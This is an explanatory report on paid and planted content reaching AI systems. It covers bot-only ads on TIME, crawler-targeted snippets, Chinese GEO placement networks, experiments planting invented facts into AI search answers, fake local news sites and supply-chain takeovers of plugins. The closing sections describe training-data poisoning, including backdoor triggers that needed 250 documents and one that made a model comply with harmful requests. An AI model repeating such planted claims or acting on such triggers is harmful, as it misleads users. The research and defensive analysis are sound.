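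Two software developers found out what TIME sends to bots by making requests under the names of different crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, requested one health article as the Chrome browser and got an ordinary web page of 303,235 bytes. Requesting the same address as Anthropic's ClaudeBot returned 13,409 bytes of markdown. That article had no advertisement, but the bot version of TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025 contained questions about the bank Ally, including "Which banks offer early direct deposit?" The human version did not mention Ally. The Register later replicated the findings, according to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*.

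In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) found advertisements on about a quarter of the pages he requested, placed between the headline and the journalism. On those pages, the sponsor's material made up 41% to 70% of the text by size. Some of this text is probably repeated, because the advertisement for Ally, a bank, gives questions and answers in ordinary text and then adds a block of structured data for the same kind of material. The answers name Ally first and are vague about its competitors. Tables of facts about the bank include a column for sources, which Lane thinks is meant to make a brand's claims look like cited facts.

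The two tests gave different results about which bots TIME admits. Schmalbach reported that TIME refused OpenAI's training crawler and the agent that fetches pages during a chat. Lane got the same refusals at first, using the command-line tool curl, and based a theory of TIME's strategy on them. When he repeated the requests in Python, TIME sent the page and the advertisement to both bots. He concluded that TIME's defences were rejecting curl when it posed as a bot. Schmalbach's refusals may well have the same cause. Both developers were only imitating crawlers, so their results show what TIME sends out but not what the AI companies keep.

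Some TIME articles get more visitors from AI services than they get AI citations. Howard takes this as proof that AI companies store much of what their models read and use it later. If he is right, an advertisement that an agent remembers would be worth more than one a person sees. This evidence is thin, because a tool that misses some citations would produce the same mismatch.

Mobian measures results by asking AI search engines the advertisement's own questions and scoring how visible the brand is in the answers, and how favourable and accurate they are. Digiday's *Media Briefing* noted that this method does not record whether any real user received the sponsor's text, which made some advertising buyers sceptical. An attacker interested in one particular question can measure the effect more easily, by asking it before and after the advertisement runs. Demand has grown anyway. By late October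 TIME had held more than 30 meetings with interested brands and several new advertisers were starting campaigns, according to Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of reporting by The Information.

### Perplexity's objection and the charge of cloaking

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, announced in August that it had blocked the ads. Its chief communications officer, Jesse Dwyer, warned that publishers who use "deceptive advertising like markdown ads" risk a lower trust score in Perplexity's search index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*. A lower score could hurt TIME's journalism as well as its advertising. Perplexity didn't answer questions about what it counts as deceptive or how the block works.

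TIME did not comment to Digiday at the time. Howard later told The Media Copilot's podcast that TIME had met Perplexity, shown it the markdown and ordinary pages side by side, and not changed its position. He called the format "the most transparent and cleanest way to present to an AI crawler the information" and said Perplexity's crawlers had not slowed down. Goodhart argued in defence that a model can weigh the sponsor's information and decide whether to use it.

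The wider criticism of the format is that it is cloaking, which means showing a crawler different content from what a human visitor sees at the same address. Search engines punish cloaking because it lets a website earn a ranking with one page and show people another. Converting an article to markdown seems harmless because it leaves the words unchanged, but adding a bank's advertisement to the bots' copy changes them, and Lane considers that textbook cloaking. TIME sends Google's crawler the same page it sends human readers, and Lane suggests this is probably because Google has punished cloaking for years.

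Howard and Goodhart point out that AI agents already receive advertisements when they fetch ordinary web pages, but readers can see those advertisements too and complain about them. TIME subscribers would have to impersonate a crawler to see what the magazine publishes for Ally, so they are less able to object to it.

Perplexity's block also exposes a problem with honest labels, which help AI companies find the advertisements and discard them. Perplexity has made clear that it will not reward TIME for having a label. If other AI companies do the same, publishers that want to keep selling such advertisements will be tempted to leave the label off.

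### Can a label survive the trip to an answer?

Oasy, a startup in Amsterdam, offers a similar service free to any publisher. It connects to the network that delivers the publisher's pages, such as Cloudflare, and detects AI crawlers. It then adds a short sponsored text only to the page the crawler receives, so human readers never see it. Advertisers pay per thousand bot visits, with one placement per page, according to The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026). The Media Copilot disclosed that it runs Oasy on its own site.

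The advertiser therefore pays for deliveries to a bot, and nobody promises that the brand will appear in an answer. Co-founder Choy Travers told Digiday that the aim is to "influence the chance" that it will. He compares the result to a motorway billboard, where nobody knows which of the people who saw it bought something because of it. A competitor, OpenAds, wants to put a unique discount code in each advertisement. If the code appeared in a chatbot's answer and a customer used it, the advertiser could trace the sale.

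AI search systems usually split a page into short passages called chunks, then retrieve only the chunks that seem relevant to a question. Oasy keeps its message and its disclosure label together as a single chunk, and Travers claims that no AI system can therefore take in one without the other.

TIME's advertisements are long enough that a system could separate most of the text from its label. Lane measured the Project Management Institute's at about 20 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 characters. A system that cuts text every 2,000 characters would split it into about ten chunks, and only the first would include the label at the top. TIME also marks the end of an advertisement, according to Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*, so the last chunk might carry a notice too. The chunks in between would contain a sponsor's claims from time.com with nothing to identify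 them as advertising. A system that cuts at headings could do worse, because it would separate each question and answer from the label.

A short text is much less likely to be split. If Oasy's snippet were 300 characters long and the cuts fell at random, a cut would go through it about 15% of the time (300 divided by 2,000). The AI company chooses where to cut, so Oasy can make a separation unlikely but can't rule it out. A label can also disappear at other steps.

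| Stage | How the label can get lost | Does a short, self-contained snippet help? |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and cleaning | Software strips hidden comments and standard notices from the page | Only if the label is part of the visible text |
| Splitting | The label and the claim end up in different chunks | Yes, in most cases |
| Retrieval | The system picks the chunk that matches the question and leaves the labelled one behind | Yes, if the label is in the same chunk |
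| Summarising | The model repeats the claim and omits the label | No |
| Reading | The user sees the publisher's name beside the claim and doesn't open the page | No |

Summarising is probably the most serious weakness. A model that compresses several sources into one paragraph leaves out most of their words, and a sponsorship notice doesn't help answer a question about banks. Evidence from affiliate disclosures suggests that models do drop such notices, but many of these disclosures sit at the top of a long page, so they are a poor test of Oasy's format. Travers accepts that this stage is outside his control and holds the AI companies responsible if they remove the label. A proper test would put identical claims on the same site with the label in different positions, and count how often the label reached the user from each position.

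A sponsor could make its label harder to lose by writing it into the claim itself, as in "Ally says in this paid advertisement that it has no monthly fees". Schmalbach quotes one of Ally's answers that partly does this, with the wording that Ally "describes itself" as the only bank built for life today. Those words would stay with the claim if the label were cut, though they don't mention payment.

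Oasy's promise to customers is hard to reconcile with a prominent sponsorship label. Oasy says in its profile for South Summit, a startup event, that it ensures "the right brands show up, naturally" when someone asks an AI where to open a bank account. An answer that began by naming its sponsor would not look natural to most people.

### Paid from both sides

AI companies also pay some of the publishers whose pages they read. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported that Google has been paying them according to how much their content contributes to AI answers. In August 2026, Apple was in talks to pay news publishers when Siri uses their work. Robison's *Perplexity is cutting checks to publishers following plagiarism accusations* named TIME among the first partners in Perplexity's programme for paying publishers. TIME has therefore had a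 partnership with Perplexity while selling advertisers access to Perplexity's crawlers.

An AI company that pays a publisher for contributing to its answers presumably wants the publisher's own reporting, but an advertiser pays to have its claims mixed in with that reporting. If the AI company measures the contribution by counting the pages its answers draw on, both the sponsor and the AI company could end up paying the publisher for the same text. Nobody has reported such a case, and a contract could exclude advertising from the count.

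Most publishers have no such contract. Travers estimates that licensing deals leave out more than 90% of them, though AI companies still collect their pages. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *How Publishers Can Monetize AI Visibility*, argues that publishers have real influence over AI systems and that brands will pay well for it if the industry can turn it into a product. A small publisher with falling traffic and no income from AI companies has little reason to turn down a free tool that pays, and it would probably demand less of an attacker than TIME would.

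### Is this advertising, or the sale of a name?

In TIME's defense, it labels its advertisements and names the client, although Digiday found no policy that required a label on this format. Journalism needs funding, and chatbots answer questions from a publisher's work without sending many readers back. Some of the sponsor's facts are also useful, such as whether a bank accepts cash deposits, and the bank is well placed to know them. Pachal compares a person who asks an AI for shopping advice to someone hiring a researcher. A good researcher reads the brochures and takes into account who wrote them, rather than handing over every brochure with a label on it. Pachal also doubts that labels in the answers would mean much, because nearly every shopping answer would need one, and readers might think the AI company had taken the money.

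That argument depends on the researcher knowing which pages are brochures. A model that retrieves a chunk from the middle of Ally's advertisement may not identify it as advertising. The survey Pachal cites also found that 24% of people who shop with AI use it to avoid advertisements and sponsored results, and those people have the most reason to feel cheated when an answer draws on an advertisement.

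Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, explain why advertising through sources is harder to police than advertising beside an answer. They found that the major AI companies that sell advertisements generally label them and keep them separate from the response. OpenAI states that its advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic says that advertisers will not influence Claude's. Text in a retrieved page can bypass that separation without the AI company selling anything. Qiu and Mei would ask whether anyone can detect the commercial influence, estimate what the answer would have been without it, and contest or reverse it. A user who sees only an answer recommending Ally, with a link to TIME, can do none of these.

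Howard's sales pitch appeals to "domain authority", which is the best evidence that TIME is selling its name as well as its space. The deal is ordinary advertising as long as the text keeps the label disclosing the payment, but once a chunk loses that label, the AI system relying on it can no longer detect the payment. The effect is then the same as an attack, whatever TIME intended.

Publishers can also label only the deals they know about. According to a New York Times report summarised by Digiday, Forbes fired a top editor in August 2026 after discovering that he had accepted an undisclosed $6 million from the founder of Shook Research, which works with Forbes on its rankings of wealth advisers.

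## How much of what AI assistants cite has been paid for?

GetCited's scan of shopping answers could count only the commercial ties that websites disclosed. To find hidden ones, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, paid a GEO company for two articles promoting a fictitious firm. Starting from the accounts that published the articles, they found thousands of similar accounts in China and checked how often nine AI assistants cited articles from these accounts.

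The method works because every paid article has to name the customer. If an account that praises the fictitious firm also praises an obscure brand of liver pills, a search for that brand will turn up other accounts that praise it, which will promote further brands. The researchers had a language model pick brand names out of the titles and discard any that ordinary writers often mention. They then searched for the remaining names on three publishing platforms: Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles; Baijiahao, which belongs to the search company Baidu; and 360kuai, which belongs to Baidu's rival Qihoo 360.

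By October 23, 2026, the search had found 3,755 accounts that passed the researchers' test for belonging to the network. They collected the articles of 2,016 of these accounts and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that they classed as placements. They estimate that they found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts that this method could reach, 74% of those on Baijiahao and 90% of those on 360kuai.

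### How reliable is the count?

An account counted as part of the network if it had published something in 2025 or later and showed at least one of three signs of coordination: promoting two or more of the clients, using the same or a very similar title as another account promoting the same client, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. An independent blogger who had reviewed two of the brands might meet these criteria.

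One person checked the rule by reading the complete article lists of a sample of Bilibili accounts. The checker reached a definite verdict on 72 of them, judging 65 to be in the network and 7 to be ordinary. The rule had accepted 60 of the network accounts and 5 of the ordinary ones, so its precision, the share of accepted accounts that belonged to the network, was 92.3%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that accepted all 72 accounts would have scored 90.3%. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven ordinary accounts are too few to show how well the rule excludes such accounts.

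The number of placements is less certain still. Only 11% of them name an identified client in the title. The researchers classified the rest by typical wording, by the account's history, or with a program trained on a language model's judgements. A human checker agreed with the final label on 89% of 153 articles, but chance would have given agreement on about 77%. The only articles in the study that were certainly paid for are the two the researchers ordered.

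The timing of the posts is stronger evidence that the accounts work together. For 98 of 175 lesser-known clients on Bilibili, accounts promoted the same client in the same weeks more often than chance would explain. The result held when the researchers left out accounts that qualified only by posting on the same day as others. One pair of accounts on different platforms shared 737 titles, and 99% of the copies appeared within an hour of the original, which doesn't happen when writers work independently. Still, the timing doesn't show who runs the accounts, and several companies may share them.

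### Articles with almost no readers

Most of the clients are ordinary businesses. Consumer goods, health products, finance, beauty and education account for over 90% of the placements for lesser-known clients, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mostly gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. Bad advice about some of these products, such as stock tips and pills for fatty liver, can still hurt buyers.

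Many of the accounts have names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, and they mix reposted news with their placements. The median Bilibili account among them has nine followers, so its articles depend on search engines and AI assistants to find them. Of the Bilibili accounts the researchers studied most closely, 68% published a placement as their first article.

The articles increasingly resemble answers to a shopper's question. On those Bilibili accounts, ranked recommendation lists grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. A typical title is a question about which brand is best, and the article ranks the client first. One page that assistants cited, on the website Sina Finance, ranked a brand of the supplement quercetin first for a supposed 87% lead in "lung-clearing effect".

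The campaign for one bicycle maker shows how such a claim can reach an assistant's answer. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the company. Many put it at the top of a supposed hierarchy of "one king and four queens". When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's Gemini also repeated it. Google's AI Overviews, however, named an established rival as king and attributed the company's title to commercial promotion.

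### What the nine assistants cited

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked the assistants nine questions like those the placements answer, such as which brand of liver pills is good. They asked most assistants each question three times. The researchers could open 1,580 different pages cited in the answers, and they traced these pages to the network in three ways.

The strictest method counts a page only if a network account published it, and finds 4.5% of pages. Other websites also carry copies of many placements, so the second method adds pages whose title matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account. That raises the share to 7.2%. The broadest method adds every page that names the client, which raises it to 20%. This is an upper limit, because it includes honest reviews and news reports about the client. Removing false matches and the work of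 genuine news outlets lowers the first two figures to 3.9% and 5.8%.

The last two columns of the table come from a second test, which compared how often answers named a client and how often they named a leading brand in the same category.

| Assistant | Cited pages from network accounts | With copies and bylines | With every page naming the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
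|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
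| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin accounts for most of the 4.5%. About 61 of the 338 pages it cited, or 18%, came from network accounts. The other eight assistants cited roughly a dozen such pages out of more than 1,300, or about 1%. Baidu owns both Wenxin and Baijiahao, the source of 27% of Wenxin's citations. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same preference with a different set of questions, with Wenxin citing Baidu's own websites almost 14 times as often as other AI search tools did. The seller's access to Wenxin therefore depends heavily on Baidu's decision to rely on its own platform.

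These percentages don't measure the share of all AI citations that were paid for. Tang and colleagues took their questions from the titles of the placements, so the network should appear in answers more often than it would for random questions. But they searched for only one network on three platforms, and their stricter counts exclude other sellers' placements. The ChatGPT results come from 2024 GPT-4o models accessed through an API, so they are weak evidence about the current product.

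### Did the placements win recommendations?

The second test covered 14 clients with long campaigns. The researchers asked eight assistants one question about each client's category, again three times. The assistants named the client in 52% of the 334 answers and the leading brand in 68%. The campaigns may not explain the 52% rate, which looks high for little-known companies. Nobody recorded how often the assistants named these clients before the campaigns began, and some of the clients also had genuine press coverage.

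There were only fourteen questions, and the results varied greatly between them. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, but in at most 17% in four others, including cat food. Once the researchers allowed for this variation, the gap between clients and leaders was no longer statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from clients trailing the leaders by 37 percentage points to beating them by 7.

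Publishing more didn't seem to make the assistants name a client more often. Among the 14 clients, the number of placements in the previous year had no significant relationship with how often the assistants named them. All 14 published heavily, which could hide an effect, but a separate test of 40 clients with a wider range of volumes found no relationship either.

In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page did, and 15% of the time otherwise. There would probably be a gap even if the placements had no effect, because a popular brand is likely to appear both in the pages an assistant finds and in its model's training data.

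When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers also mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending the company. GEO companies that advertised through the network had more success. When asked which GEO company to hire, the assistants named at least one of them in 21 of 25 answers.

### After the television exposure

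In March 2026, a CCTV broadcast about an imaginary wristband, the Apollo 9, showed the Chinese public how companies sell places in AI recommendations. According to China Media Project, an insider invented the product in an afternoon, and a chatbot was recommending it within hours. Three days later, several platforms were recommending it. One seller told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed them a place in the top three on any AI platform. Three-month subscriptions to such services cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (roughly $520 to $4,765).

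The wristband demonstration was shown on television, and it probably wouldn't have aired if it had failed. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, the broadcast didn't name the two chatbots it showed ranking the wristband, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same chatbots. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the seller's guarantee was worth little, because the assistants rarely named clients in some categories.

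After CCTV exposed the network, the number of core Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month did not fall, but the articles changed. Articles titled as rankings fell from 50% of those accounts' placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while those titled with only a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The sellers may have been avoiding attention, since CCTV had used ranked lists as its example, or their clients may have wanted something different.

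The bicycle company's campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 new placements took other forms. Many warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading and explained the company's "real" position. Most of the 27 accounts posting these corrections had already posted for the company, and 16 had published rankings for it in August. The switch came in the same month as a bulletin from China's internet regulator condemning malicious GEO marketing, though the researchers could not establish that the bulletin caused it. A filter for ranked lists would have missed the new articles, which still promoted the company's bicycles.

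### A made-up concept and a $14 purchase

Tang and colleagues could only observe what assistants did with articles that were already online. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran an experiment that comes much closer to showing cause. In April 2026 they published articles about a concept they had made up, and planted distinctive names, phrases and figures in them. The concept had not appeared on the web before, so any AI search tool that repeated one of those details had almost certainly got it from the articles.

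Eight of ten tools cited the articles within seven days. Southern's summary counted four because it covered only the tools for the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity). From the day each tool first cited an article about the concept, 63% of answers on the subject cited one and 32% repeated a planted detail.

Two other topics, an opinion on a widely covered subject and a fictional product, did much worse. Three tools cited each of them, and none of the English-language tools cited the product. Even after the first citation, planted details appeared in only about 4% of answers on the opinion and 5% on the product. The opinion had to compete with existing pages. The product was new, but the researchers asked whether to buy it and how it compared with alternatives, which probably brought in pages about real products.

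The experiment also worked with other made-up topics. Liu and colleagues invented ten more, including foods, places and products, and published just three posts on each. Nine of the ten got into at least one tool's answers, and 32% of the 2,100 answers cited the posts. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, got a similar result with 56 thinly covered subjects. A single planted page on each got into 31% of the answers from three AI systems. An attacker who can choose the subject therefore has reason to choose one that nobody else has written about.

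The choice of website also matters. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places, then put one article from each pair on a platform that AI search tools often cite and the other on a platform they rarely or never cite. In every pair, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in an answer sooner. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts before any tool used one, and none of the 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site had appeared in an answer after a week. But Germain's hot-dog page reached several chatbots from a personal website within a day, so a famous host isn't always necessary. Liu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the tools give more weight to the often-cited platforms or just check them more often for new pages.

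Of the 22 popular platforms the researchers tested, 15 put only low or moderate obstacles in the way of posting from a new account. Paying a seller to post takes even less effort. Liu and colleagues paid one $14 to promote an imaginary scientific imaging method called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes the seller had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour later, ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it doesn't show how often such purchases work.

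AI assistants can keep citing articles after they are taken down. The researchers deleted all the articles from their first experiment after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing those about the made-up concept until the test ended four days later. A newspaper that discovers a paid article was false could delete it and still be named as the source of the claim in AI answers.

### Bought outlets and owned ones

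In the Chinese studies, the sellers mostly posted through accounts they controlled. No editor approved the text, so the sellers relied on the standing of Baijiahao or Sohu with the AI companies. Someone with more money and patience can set up an entire news site.

Huo (2026) investigated such a case for the American broadcaster NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. Less than two weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan", citing a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon described itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

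Ten supposed local news sites each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited at least one of the network's articles in 19 test responses, about half the total. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so not every AI search system has this weakness. Huo reported that NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee and one of the candidates, JoAnna Mendoza, denied any involvement.

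Few outlets are likely to have compared the candidates' plans on a particular issue in a local House race, so a new site with no reputation can fill the gap, as it can with an invented concept. But the sample is small, and NPR chose races in which the sites were active, so ChatGPT probably cites those sites in far fewer than half of its answers about elections in general.

Propaganda outlets that openly belong to a government are easier to deal with, because an AI company can put them on a list. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how chatbots handled false claims from foreign states. The chatbots failed less often than search engines, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The comparison is a little uneven, because a chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged, while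 a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page were false. Chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them.

An owned outlet is also easier to detect than a paid article in an established newspaper. Anyone who opens the Kalamazoo Beacon can see that all its stories are about one man. The paid article appears among thousands of stories by real reporters, so browsing the site would make it seem more credible.

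Tang and colleagues' rule picked up 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored content, but they left these out of their analysis. Nine of the 1,580 pages that the assistants cited, or about 0.6%, came from such outlets. The researchers didn't report how many of those nine were sponsored.

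## Can software vendors and data suppliers be turned in the same way?

Unlike a publisher, which sells space on its own pages, a software maker can sell the power to change programs that people have already installed. Most users approve a program once and then let it update automatically. Whoever buys the product takes over its users and the channel that delivers its updates, and can also get the key used to sign those updates, if there is one. Users still see the same name and may never learn that the program has a new owner.

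### Products that changed hands

WordPress is software for running websites, and its plugins add features such as countdown timers and photo galleries. In early 2025 a buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum for Essential Plugin, an Indian business with more than 30 free plugins and falling revenue. The sale went through Flippa, a public marketplace for online businesses, which later published a case study of it. Austin Ginder, who maintains WordPress sites for clients, reconstructed the sale and the backdoor attack in anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*. The plugins had about 400,000 installations, according to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026).

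The new owner first changed the code in August 2025. The update note listed only a compatibility check, but the update added 191 lines, including a backdoor that let the owner's server run commands on every site with the plugin. The owner left the backdoor unused until April 2026, then used it to plant code that fetched spam links and fake pages and showed them only to Googlebot, Google's crawler. WordPress.org closed all 31 of the business's plugins within about two days and forced a corrected version onto the sites. That version disabled the backdoor but left any spam code already planted running.

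Ginder noted that WordPress.org doesn't review changes of ownership or tell users about them. It also doesn't require developers to sign their updates, according to The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them*, so users had no signature to check. The one public clue came in May 2025, almost three months before the backdoor appeared, when the plugins' files began to name a new author.

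The sale of polyfill.io in February 2024 affected a similar number of websites. A polyfill is code that gives an old browser a feature it lacks. A website used the service by adding one line to its pages, which made each visitor's browser load a script from polyfill.io. The buyer, Funnull, acquired both the domain and the account that held the code. The US Treasury describes Funnull as based in the Philippines, while Censys' *Polyfill.io Supply Chain Attack* (2024) describes it as Chinese.

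Andrew Betts, who had created the service, publicly told website owners that month to remove it, according to cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026). Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, set up its own copy of the code as a precaution, but most sites kept the original link. From June 8 polyfill.io served malicious code, according to Techzine's *Cloudflare redirects all Pollyfill.io links on its customers’ sites to secure mirror*. The code sent some mobile visitors to betting and adult sites, but only once per device, and stopped when it detected a site administrator. The security firm Sansec exposed it on June 25, and the domain's registrar suspended polyfill.io two days later.

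Censys counted 384,773 web hosts that still linked to the service on July 2, while cside counted more than 490,000 websites. According to cside, the widely reported figure of 100,000 was the maximum number of results a search tool would display. cside sells protection against such attacks, but Censys's independent count also suggests that 100,000 was far too low. In May 2026, 61,593 pages still contained the link.

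In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Funnull, mainly for supplying infrastructure to investment scams. US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* adds that the company bought "a repository of code used by web developers" and altered it to redirect visitors. The description fits polyfill.io, though the notice doesn't name it.

### Paying a developer to add code

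An attacker can also pay a developer to add code to a product while the developer keeps the product. In Krebs on Security (2021), the journalist Brian Krebs described how Infatica, a Singapore company, did this with browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser. Infatica's code routed its customers' web traffic through the browsers of people who used the extensions. The company offered developers $15 to $45 a month for every 1,000 active users.

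Hao Nguyen, whose extension ModHeader had more than 400,000 users, expected at least $1,500 a month from a deal with Infatica. He had turned down other companies because their code would have let them insert anything they liked at any time. He tried Infatica's code but removed it within days, after users found out and left angry reviews.

A newer company, Mellowtel, is closer to the AI industry. Its code opens web pages in a hidden frame inside a user's browser and sends the contents back to the company. Mellowtel says this helps AI labs and startups train their models. Developers get 55% of the revenue, according to Ali in *The Road Ahead*. CyberInsider reported that in July 2025 the security researcher John Tuckner identified 245 extensions containing the code, with about a million active installations in total. The code's online repository dates from February 2024, according to ecosyste.ms,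 but individual extensions may have adopted it much later.

Tuckner warned that the code removed browser protections and exploited users who didn't know about it. Ali, who runs the company, replied that the change affected only hidden frames for a few seconds. He also said users must give explicit consent, and called any extension that skips this step malware. CyberInsider doesn't report that anyone altered the text of the collected pages, but the arrangement puts paid extension developers between public websites and companies that may use the pages for training.

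| Product | What the buyer got | Price | Reach | From harmful change to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display Widgets, a WordPress plugin (2017) | The plugin | $15,000 | 200,000 installations | Not reported |
| polyfill.io (2024) | The domain and the code | Not reported | 384,773 hosts or more | 17 days |
| Essential Plugin (2025) | The whole business | Six figures | 400,000 installations | Eight months |
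| Extensions containing Mellowtel (2025) | Room for its code | 55% of revenue | About 1 million installations | Disputed; the company marketed the code openly |

Display Widgets, which anchor.host reports as an earlier case of the same kind, sold for the equivalent of 7.5 cents per installation. Essential Plugin's buyer paid between 25 cents and $2.50 per installation. Infatica's rate is 1.5 to 4.5 cents per user per month, which would add up to the Display Widgets price within five months. The comparison is rough, because a plugin installation is a whole website and an extension user is one person.

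### Which changes reach a crawler?

The WordPress plugins ran on the web server, so their owner could change a page before anyone received it. The polyfill.io script ran in the visitor's browser, after the page had arrived. The difference matters because developers build many training sets from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that stores each page as the server sends it, without running scripts. Words added by a plugin could have appeared in the archive, but words added by the polyfill.io script would not have. A crawler that runs scripts as a browser does would collect both.

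*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that most automated web advertising stays out of training text for the same reason. Scripts load the advertisement after the page arrives, so the archived copy contains only an empty ad slot. TIME's advertisements for AI agents are different because their text is in the page itself.

Essential Plugin's owner targeted Googlebot, but code on the server could identify an AI company's crawler just as easily. The site's owner would then be vouching for text that only the crawler saw. This method involves buying plugins from willing sellers and using them to break into websites without the website owners' consent.

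### How many documents does it take?

Researchers used to describe data poisoning by the percentage of the training data that an attacker controlled, often 0.1%. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. A model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) might learn from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

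Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They trained three copies of each combination to measure the effect of chance, and gave some of the smaller models half or double the usual amount of clean text.

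Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a few hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and researchers can measure it without training the model further. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down.

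The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also tested fine-tuning, a later stage of training on examples of good answers. In that test, poisoned examples taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

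### The way into a training set

Several parties handle text before it reaches a model. A website's owner decides what goes on a page, and a crawler's operator decides which pages to collect. Software then extracts the readable text and discards menus and other clutter. The people who build the dataset filter the result, and a developer who downloads or buys it may filter it again. In fine-tuning, outside contractors often supply the examples. Most of the checks along the way concern quality. Graf and colleagues explain that the usual filters remove blocked addresses, repetitive pages and badly written text, but were not designed to detect attackers.

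Early work looked for weaknesses at the start of this chain. Some datasets contain only web addresses, from which users have to download the contents themselves. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired domains still listed in such a dataset and change what later users receive. They also showed how to poison a dataset through edits to Wikipedia.

These methods are less central now. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training set, and all of those in two other large open sets. It stores copies of pages, so someone who buys a domain today cannot alter last year's copy, although the next crawl may pick up the new owner's text. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. Carlini and colleagues also didn't check whether their text would get through the later filters.

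Graf and colleagues tested whether comments that anyone can post under an article could reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies with short questions and answers of their own. The extraction software kept 71.9% of these comments, and Dolma 3's filters then kept 5.5% of the pages that carried them. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page would end up in the training set.

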